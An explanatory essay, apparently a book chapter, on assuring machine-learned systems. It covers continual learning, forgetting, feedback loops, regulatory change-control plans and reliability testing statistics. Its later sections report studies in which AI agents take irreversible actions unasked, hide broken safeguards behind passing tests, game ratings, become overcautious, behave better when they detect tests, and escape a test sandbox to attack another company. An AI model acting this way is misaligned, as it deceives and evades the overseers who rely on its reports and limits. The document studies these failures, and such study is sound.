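Nolte and colleagues would attribute much of this to conditions on open roads rather than to machine learning. Noisy sensors and unpredictable road users, for example, also cause problems for hand-written software.

In one case study, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out from between two of them. The mistake is in the specification, which omits the fact that parked vehicles create hidden areas where people may be standing. Hand-written software that met the same specification would hit the pedestrian too. For either kind of software, engineers first have to add hidden areas to the specification. They can then write a rule for slowing down in the hand-written software, or add images with labelled hidden areas to the learned system's training data.

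The argument explains gaps in coverage well. Replacing a network with rules would not close them, because a programmer who never thought of horses would not have written a rule for them. The argument also explains much of the need to monitor vehicles after release. Nolte and colleagues say that, whatever the software, evidence against a developer's assumptions should lead to a new assessment and, in severe cases, to grounding the fleet.

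But trained models also fail in closed worlds, where every possible input is known in advance. The modular addition network could receive only 12,769 pairs of numbers, yet for much of its training it gave wrong answers for most of the pairs it had not been trained on. Emergent misalignment does not require an open world either, since Betley and colleagues found it by asking GPT-4o the same questions before and after fine-tuning, which changed only the model's parameters.

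Nolte and colleagues consider several difficulties specific to AI, including networks with up to trillions of interacting parameters that nobody can understand by reading, large changes in output after slight changes in input, and the need to show that a dataset is correctly labeled and covers enough cases. Learning only partly explains the sensitivity to small changes. A hand-written formula that computed a weighted sum of 1,000 pixel values would have the same weakness, but people seldom write such formulas because they cannot tell what the weights should be.

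Their list omits the side effects of further training, which are probably the clearest difference between learned and rule-based systems. Changing one part of an ordinary program can also break another, as XCON's maintainers knew, but they could search the rules for everything that used the changed part. A developer who fine-tunes a language model has no such rules to search. Goal misgeneralisation is also different in written software. A programmer may well write down the wrong goal, but another programmer can read it before the program runs.

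If engineers replace a neural network that reads camera images with a radar and the two-second rule, nobody can defeat the brake by altering pixels, and retraining can't change how it behaves. But the engineers still have to anticipate cases such as a pedestrian behind a parked van.

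## Systems that keep learning after release

In most machine-learned products, the model stays fixed between updates. When a car maker discovers that its braking network misses pedestrians behind parked vans, the cars already on the road keep that fault until engineers have collected new images, trained and tested another version, and sent it to the cars.

A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation even though its model does not change. If a user mentions her name, the chatbot can use it ten minutes later because the program around the model feeds the conversation back in with each new message. In a new conversation the name is gone, unless the program saved it in a file and adds that file to the prompt. The company may also use stored conversations to train a later version of the model, after developers have selected the data.

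Most deployed models do not keep learning while people use them. Some systems do, and in others the model stays fixed while something around it changes.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes *learned AI*, which stays the same during operation, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing. The developer of a learned system may record data in flight and use it to train a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance before release, which limits how often the system can be updated.

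A system that keeps learning has no final version to assess. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process, which it regards as a research problem. Such a system might learn something false, or something true only of recent conditions such as last week's weather, and lose its original safety margin. The agency suggests that new rules may be necessary, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. For now, aviation regulators accept only frozen models, which do not learn during operation.

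Freezing a model also has a drawback on open roads, where its error rate rises as new kinds of vehicle appear. The National Academies consider a continuing cycle of improvement a requirement there. Someone has to notice each new kind of vehicle, gather training and test data for it, retrain the perception model and adapt the software that plans the car's path.

Parameters are only one of the things that can change in use:

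| What changes | Example | The model's parameters | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, during use | A spam filter adjusts its weights whenever a user marks a message | Change | Restore an earlier copy |
| Stored memory | An assistant saves a note that its user prefers morning flights | Stay fixed | Delete the note, once someone has found it |
| Retrieved documents | A support chatbot looks up a price list that staff have edited | Stay fixed | Restore the old list |
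| Tools | A coding assistant writes a script and saves it for later tasks | Stay fixed | Remove the script and check where it ran |
| The whole version | The developer replaces the model behind a chatbot | New set | Reinstall the old version |

The second and fourth rows matter most for *agents*, which are language models in a program that lets them take actions such as running code or browsing the web. An agent whose model is frozen but whose memory grows behaves differently from month to month. Under the FAA's definitions, the agent is learning AI, although its model is learned AI.

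### A step that overwrites an old answer

Suppose a model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ with weights (1, 0), and correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). A new record then arrives with the input (1, 1) and the correct output 0. The model outputs 1 for this input, so its error is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, which is (1, 1). One training step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5). The model now correctly outputs 0 for (1, 1), but its output for (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

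The model could fit both records, since weights of (1, −1) give 1 on the old input and 0 on the new one. The step did not lead to those weights because the loss on the new record contains no term for the old one.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, give a formula for the damage. If the old loss is at its minimum and the step is small,

increase in old loss ≈ (η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*

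where η is the learning rate, *g* is the gradient of the new loss, and *H* is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights move. In the example the old loss depends only on *w*₁, so only the movement of that weight counts, and the increase is ½ × 0.5² × 1 = 0.125. A step that moved *w*₂ alone would have done no harm. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does.

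One remedy is to keep the old record and train on it again. If the program alternates between the two records, each round shrinks the remaining error on the old one by a quarter, and after ten rounds the old output is back to 0.97. Another is to add a penalty for moving weights that mattered before:

½ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here *F*ᵢ is an estimate of how important parameter *i* was to the earlier tasks. If the program penalises only *w*₁ in the example, training leads to (1, −1). In a large network, each parameter's importance is much harder to estimate, and nearly every parameter serves many tasks.

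A network that learns something new can lose what it learned before, and researchers call severe cases *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involved the number 1, then sums that involved 2, and the network could no longer do the first set. Ordinary training mostly avoids this problem by shuffling the data so that old and new examples are mixed. A system that learns in use receives data in the order events happen, so a delivery robot gets three months of summer pavements and then three months of snow.

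### Better on average, worse for some

Developers who retrain a model on all their data can still break cases that used to work. Suppose the old version classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new version 930. The update may have corrected 30 errors and introduced none, or corrected 100 and introduced 70. Accuracy is 93% in both cases, so engineers have to compare the two versions image by image to find the newly broken cases, which they call *regressions*.

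Some regressions would occur even if the data had not changed, because retraining with a new random seed is enough to change many individual answers. Regressions also cause harm that accuracy does not measure. A radiologist who has learned that the old version misreads images with pacemakers knows to double-check them, but that knowledge may be out of date after an update.

A system can forget even when its parameters don't change. Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.1 rewrite an agent's workflow, the written sequence of steps and instructions it follows, whenever the agent failed at a difficult customer-service task. The rewrites tended to add checks. Each was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they made the agent reject valid but slightly unusual actions and give up on tasks it could have finished.

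The researchers then repeated the process while reminding GPT-5.1 of the original workflow's aims and output rules. The resulting agents solved 52.8 per cent of simple tasks and 33.4 per cent of difficult ones, compared with 41.8 and 23.9 per cent for the unrestricted rewrites. Both simple-task figures were measured after rewriting, so they compare the two methods but do not show how much ability the agents lost under the unrestricted one.

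### Outputs that become data

A *feedback loop* arises when a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a hospital model raises an alarm for patients with a certain blood reading. Of 100 such patients, 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alarm by treating all 100 early, and only 10 develop sepsis. When the developer retrains the model on these records, the reading appears to carry a risk of 10 per cent. If the alarm threshold is 20 per cent, the new version raises no alarm for patients with this reading, doctors no longer treat them early, and 40 in 100 develop sepsis again.

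The silent version would have scored better on a test using recent records, because those records contain the same distortion as the training data. The developer can avoid the error by recording which patients received treatment because of an alarm. Yearly retraining was enough to create the loop in this example, even though the model was frozen for the rest of the year. Learning in use makes the loop run faster, which leaves less time to notice it.

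Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of a system that learned the wrong things from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

Tay may not have learned much in those hours. Many of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", which involves no learning. That function can't explain everything, because other posts answered ordinary questions. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler. Microsoft had advertised that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it, but had also credited its replies to public data and to writers, including improvisational comedians.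 It published no technical account of whether users' messages changed the model's parameters, were stored as possible replies, or merely served as context. The episode is good evidence that people will attack a system that reuses their words, but it does little to show that a day of conversation can retrain a model.

### A model that writes its own training data

Researchers have since built language models that do change their own parameters. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of implications, called a *self-edit*. The program fine-tunes the model on this list and then asks it questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. If the answers improve, the program trains the model to write more self-edits like that one.

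Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning, only 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself, and 39.7 per cent after training on implications it had written. After two rounds of training in how to write them, its score rose to 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent achieved with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the researchers trained a single model on 200 passages at once, SEAL's score fell to 43.8 per cent, probably because the updates interfered with each other.

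The researchers also let a smaller model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. After practice, 29 of its 40 attempts (72.5 per cent) led to a correct solution, compared with 8 of 40 (20 per cent) before. The test used eight puzzles that the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a series of passages, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually but did not collapse, and the method included nothing to prevent the decline. The method also differs considerably from a product that learns from its customers, because people supplied the passages and questions, and each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate.

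### Memories of harmless work

Agents with lasting memory are already in wide use, and the evidence of harm from them is stronger. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary programming tasks for three rounds, saving a summary of the strategies that had worked. They then asked it for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the saved strategies but only 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. When the researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only, refusals rose to 66.9 per cent.

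A longer prompt might weaken a model's caution whatever the prompt contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories of harmless web and household tasks, then measured how often each carried out harmful instructions. The rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 per cent.

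In a second version of the experiment, where the memory kept growing during the test, GPT-4o reached 51 per cent. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it scored 38 per cent, almost the same as at the start, so the content of the memories caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the stored experience described how to complete a task and hardly any of it covered when to stop, and that retrieving more of it made the agents less safe. Memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

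Memory can also cause a sudden change. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent's safety every ten rounds. The results were stable until round 50 and collapsed at round 60. In between, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Nothing in the round 50 test results predicted the collapse. This was one simulated run with ten test questions, so it is weak evidence of how often such a collapse would happen.

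The same researchers looked at tools that agents write and save. In 25 pairs of tasks, the first task invited the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files, and the second task used it where security mattered. An average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks went wrong across eight models, either because the tool was insecure or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. Language models often write insecure code anyway, and the experiment did not test agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it does not show how much saving tools contributed to the failures. Saving a tool does mean that one flaw can recur in every later task that uses the tool.

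*The Memory Trap* (2026) extends these findings to frontier agents. In simulated high-stakes tasks, agents with memories of harmless sessions took irreversible actions without asking the user, skipped safety checks, and hid broken safeguards behind passing tests. Sometimes the agent introduced the error when it wrote its note. For example, "no need to ask before deleting these temporary files" might become "the user does not want to confirm deletions". But the agents also overgeneralized from plain transcripts, so more accurate notes would solve only part of the problem. Filtering for malicious content does not help, because nobody in the earlier sessions did anything malicious.

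### Checking each change before accepting it

One safeguard is to test every change and reject the harmful ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds such a test to SEAL, so that the program measures how much a self-edit would make the model forget before accepting it.

A gate is only as reliable as the test it uses. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that trade in simulated markets and save written skills or memories. Each agent had two chances to learn from one type of market, then three chances to learn from other types. The researchers tested it on the first type before and after those three.

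Measuring forgetting requires accounting for chance variation and the size of declines, as well as how often they occur. An agent that never saved anything still did worse on the second test in 23.6 per cent of cases, purely because its decisions vary from run to run. An agent using an updating method called SkillOpt did worse in only 20.8 per cent of cases, so a developer who counted only how often performance declined would have judged it safer. But when it did worse, its score fell by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the agent without memory.

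The researchers then compared a program that accepted updates freely with one that had to pass checks for improvement and for regressions. The checks halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0 to 16.5 per cent. Validation results agreed with performance on unseen cases about 56 per cent of the time under either policy, so the checks made the agents more stable mainly by accepting fewer changes. If each update opportunity independently carried a 6.2 per cent chance of a harmful change, the chance of at least one would reach 47 per cent after ten opportunities.

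When an agent learns by storing memories, it is hard to tell which memory caused a bad action. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that a memory's text does not show this. Running the agent again without the memory and comparing the results is a direct test, but it is too slow to do while a user waits. The paper therefore looks for a detector that can estimate each memory's effect without those extra runs in the live service.

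### Approving the limits of change in advance

Regulators of medical devices must decide when a retrained model needs a new application. If every retrained model needs one, manufacturers will leave outdated models in hospitals, but if none does, the model in use may no longer be the one the regulator approved. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make them without applying again.

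Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer's plan for modifying a device has to describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the performance tests and how updates reach users. A plan for a chest X-ray model might allow retraining on images from new scanners up to four times a year. It might also require the old version to stay in place unless the new one detects at least 92 per cent of the diseased lungs in a fixed test set, and at least 90 per cent for each type of scanner. The manufacturer would normally have to apply again if it wanted the model to detect a different disease.

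The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures to address any that remain.

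Under the July 2026 amendments, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act does not define "continue to learn". A natural reading would include an agent whose memory grows while its parameters stay fixed, but a provider could argue otherwise.

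A plan of this kind can limit which parts of a system change, which data the developer uses, how often updates happen, and how low a measured score may fall. The plan should compare every version with a fixed minimum. If it only limits each update to a loss of one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates can take a model from 95 to 85 per cent without breaking the rule.

No plan can specify which patients will get a different answer after an update, because nobody knows that until the new version exists. A limit on average performance still allows worse results for some patients, and a limit for each type of scanner protects only the groups that someone thought to list. The test data can also be misleading. In the sepsis example, the silent version would have passed a test on the latest records, so requiring fresh test data would have made the mistake more likely.

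Plans also work best when each new version can be tested before anyone uses it. A company that updates its X-ray model four times a year has four versions to test. If a million people use an agent that saves notes about their work, there are soon a million different systems, each of which changes daily. The agent's developer can restrict what the notes may contain, make them expire, or require the agent to ask before it deletes anything. It can test those restrictions on a sample of simulated users, but it cannot test each customer's agent after every note.

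## What testing before release can show

If a developer runs a fixed version of a system through a long test and sees no failure, the length of the test limits what she can claim. This limit is the same whether people wrote the software or a training procedure produced it.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails in one trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The question is how large *p* could be before a clean test becomes implausible. If engineers draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent, then

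e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes a test without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that a brake fails less than once in 100 trials. A brake that failed more often would fail at least once in at least 95 of every 100 such tests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95 per cent confidence, a single failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, so the engineer would need about 474 trials to support the same claim.

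Designers of civil airliners work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this limit leaves about one chance in ten of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

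The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

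Cars have an easier target, because people already accept the death rate of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match it. The US rate was 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The times below assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The first and third rows apply Kalra and Paddock's method to similar cases.

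| What the developer wants to show, at 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers', if no one is injured | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if no one dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20 per cent lower | 5 billion | 227 years |
| Death rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

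The figure in the last row is so large because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. It would be even larger for safer cars, which would drive more miles before that many deaths occurred.

A developer may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini's calculation allows for them. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should give a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) to another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of another million. A developer who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must therefore have more or less expected them before it.

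### Repairs during testing

Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were discussing human-written programs, so this limit is not specific to machine learning. Butler and Finelli also considered the natural objection that developers repair the faults a test reveals, so the final program is better than its test record.

Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. To meet their target, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 3 in a million billion. If the improvement continued at the same pace, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the easy faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which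 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. Repairing a camera network means retraining it, which can change its behaviour on any input, so the trials it passed before retraining are weak evidence about the new version.

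Computers have since become fast enough to make some tests much shorter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system must fail no more than once in a billion emergencies. Simulating 3 billion emergencies at a tenth of a second each would take one computer 9.5 years, or 100 computers about five weeks. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks each response right or wrong is correct. Engineers may be able to settle that doubt for software that reads a few pressure gauges. It is much harder to settle for a neural network that reads camera images, because simulated images differ from real ones.

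### Test cases that resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. So does every other test score, including an ordinary accuracy figure. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from hand-written software, where the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to predict its reliability at one site from results at another.

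The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour, but a network that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss him in the next. An hour of driving therefore provides far fewer than 108,000 independent trials, and a developer who divides 3 by the number of images will get a bound that is much too low.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that a single failure rate rarely suits a learned component, because the component's performance varies so much with the conditions. They divide the operational design domain into situations and keep a separate record for each. For example, three conditions with two values each (rain or no rain, high or low wind, day or night) give eight situations.

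Recording results separately for each condition can change the result a good deal. Suppose a pedestrian detector passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, 30 of them on rainy nights. The upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 for the whole test, but one in 10 for rainy nights. In a city where a fifth of driving is on rainy nights, the test does not rule out an overall failure rate of about 2 per cent. Herd and colleagues tried their method on a network that detects people in road images, and report that it found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single rate did not show.

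Testing every combination of conditions soon requires a very large number of trials. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, and 3,000 trials in each would require about 3 million. Someone also has to think of the right conditions. If a network has learned to recognise pedestrians by a quirk of one camera model, sorting the results by weather and time of day won't reveal it. More trials of the same kind don't resolve underspecification either, because models that differ only on untested inputs all pass.

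### What written code adds to a test

No flight software has been tested for 3 billion hours before entering service. Its developers rely on other evidence besides test results, and most of that evidence exists because people wrote the code.

When engineers can read a program's logic, one test can stand for many, so two tests are enough for the two-second rule. Structural coverage serves a similar purpose in larger programs. For the most critical flight software, aviation standards require tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car brakes only when the gap is short, the car is moving forward and the driver is not already braking. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. One test meets all three conditions, and each of the others breaks exactly one.

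Tracing tests to requirements makes coverage more useful. Engineers derive tests from the written requirements, then look for lines of code the tests never ran. Such a line means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or a programmer added behaviour nobody asked for. A team can therefore find an unwanted function without guessing what it does.

None of this applies to a neural network, where a single test case already gives full coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. Treating each unit as a branch that is either active or inactive would not fix the measure, because the network's output depends on which units are active together. A few images would exercise both states of almost every unit, but 300 units have about 10 to the power of 90 combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

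A reviewer cannot trace individual weights back to requirements. The National Academies conclude that engineers have to verify learned components mainly by testing. They should test whether the cases cover the operating conditions, how often the component is wrong, and whether it relies on accidental correlations. Testers can check for an accidental correlation, such as one between bears and snowy backgrounds, only if they already suspect it.

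The extra evidence for written software has its own limits. Two tests fully cover the two-second rule but miss its failure on ice, because coverage can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote. The effect of such practices is also hard to measure. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how much its recommended methods reduce failures. In their view, aviation's software standard required very low failure rates but accepted evidence that could not demonstrate them.

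Their later paper, however, identifies a kind of claim to which the 3/*n* limit does not apply. Reading a small program may convince an engineer that it contains no faults. If she is 99.9 per cent sure of this, and right to be, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the program will never violate its specification, however long it runs. She can't make this argument about a neural network that processes camera images, because it certainly makes errors. The National Academies write that learned perception systems will never be perfect and that designers have to plan for this.

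### Driverless taxis in four cities

A developer can measure a learned system's failure rate much more precisely once thousands of people are using it. One example is Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, whose driverless taxis depend heavily on learned models.

Waymo's own researchers produced the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of January 2025. The researchers calculated human crash rates from police reports and matched them to the same places, types of road and types of vehicle. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer crashes with other vehicles in which anyone reported an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent fewer in which an airbag opened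 (76 to 98). The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash.

This record is still too short to support a conclusion about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a better than even chance of having none. Waymo's own figures now cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses the death rate for all American roads.

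The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research group that American insurers fund, checked part of Waymo's record by comparing about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

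Waymo's rate comes from only 64 crashes. Kalra and Paddock's formula, 1.96/√64, gives a margin of about plus or minus 25 per cent, so the true reduction probably lies between 61 and 76 per cent. The researchers also had to judge from written reports which crashes a person would have reported, and the formula leaves out that uncertainty. Waymo's rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure means very little. The comparison also left out motorways, where Waymo did not drive at the time.

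The agreement between the two studies makes an error of method less likely, but because they cover largely the same miles, it does not rule out something unusual about those years and cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews this research, also describes an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which found an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with injuries over 7.1 million miles. IIHS found an 81 per cent lower rate over about seven times the distance. The methods differ, but the earlier figure would have been a good forecast of the later one.

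A learned system can therefore be predictable in aggregate, even though nobody can say where the next crash will happen. But this evidence came from carrying paying passengers on public roads, so Waymo could not have used it to decide whether to start the service. The company also updated its software during those years, so the record does not describe any single version. Even this evidence is missing for other companies because, as IIHS notes, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

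### Prompts that nobody can list

Engineers can at least describe the roads, weather and traffic a car may meet, but they have no comparable description of what users may ask a general-purpose language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and users can ask for medical advice, a poem or a working program. Nobody can draw a random sample of future prompts, because people keep finding new uses for the model.

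It is also hard to say what counts as a failure. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) notes that conventional testing relies on fixed outputs and clear right answers, and that learned systems may provide neither. A tester can see at once whether a brake came on, but to check a summary of a clinical trial's rules, she has to know the rules and decide whether an omission matters. If she uses another language model as a judge, the result depends on which model she picks.

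Zhou recommends testing for known risks, including false statements, advice outside the product's purpose and leaks of private data. For an assistant on a clinical research platform, for example, a team keeps a set of questions with approved answers and reruns them after every change. Rerunning them matters because the company that supplies the model may replace it, which can change the assistant's answers even if the rest of the software stays the same.

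Such a set is useful for catching regressions. But a person chose its questions, so the 3/*n* bound applies only to questions like those. Suppose a chatbot refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests written by testers. Even if real requests resemble the testers', a failure rate of 0.3 per cent remains possible, and a service that receives 100,000 dangerous requests a day could comply with 300 of them. Real requests may also be harder to refuse than the test requests, because people who want a harmful answer rephrase the question until they get one.

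### Answers in the training data

A benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, has a further weakness if it is public, because its questions and answers may end up in the web text that developers use for training. A model that can solve 60 per cent of 1,000 questions, and has memorised the answers to 200 of them, will score about 68 per cent. That score is about 8 points higher than the model would get on similar new questions.

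Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote over 1,000 new problems in the style of a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the public ones. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the text of the public problems, as one would expect if they had seen it in training. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap, so leakage did not explain all of their progress.

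Developers can search the training data for copies of the test, but they may miss a translation or a paraphrase. Testers can also keep their questions secret, but a secret test is harder for outsiders to check, and every use of it on a company's servers sends the questions to that company.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model may also behave better in a test than in use because its outputs depend on signs that it is being tested. Test scenarios often have features that are rare in real work, such as an invented company and a convenient opportunity to break a rule. Training can make a model's behaviour depend on these features, as it can with any others.

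Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of real tasks, but never when the task looks like a test. If nine in ten test tasks look like tests, testers will see a rate of 1 per cent. Adding more tasks of the same kind will make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

Hand-written software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with engine software that detected emissions tests and fully limited exhaust emissions only during them. But people had written that logic, and investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and no line of code contains that logic.

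In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the reasoning text that the model produced before acting often contained statements that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

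According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Apollo Research tested the model before release but gave no formal assessment. Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. These mentions are an imperfect measure of how much a model responds to signs of a test, since such signs can affect its behaviour even when its reasoning text never mentions them.

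The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of researchers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. It reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This conclusion is about general-purpose models and does not apply to a network that only detects road signs. Such a network may rely on the wrong features, but it has far less information with which to distinguish a test from real driving.

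### A test that did harm and a test that stopped a release

Testing before release can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents that it believed it had isolated when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

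The agents harmed another company although OpenAI had not released them to anyone. To measure whether a system can attack computers, testers have to let it try, so they also need evidence that the barrier around the test will hold. Past tests in which no agent escaped are only limited evidence of this, because those agents were less capable. By contrast, a closed track and a dummy are usually enough to contain the risks of testing a car's brakes.

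In late September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Testing before release can lead a company to withhold a model even when it has planned a launch.

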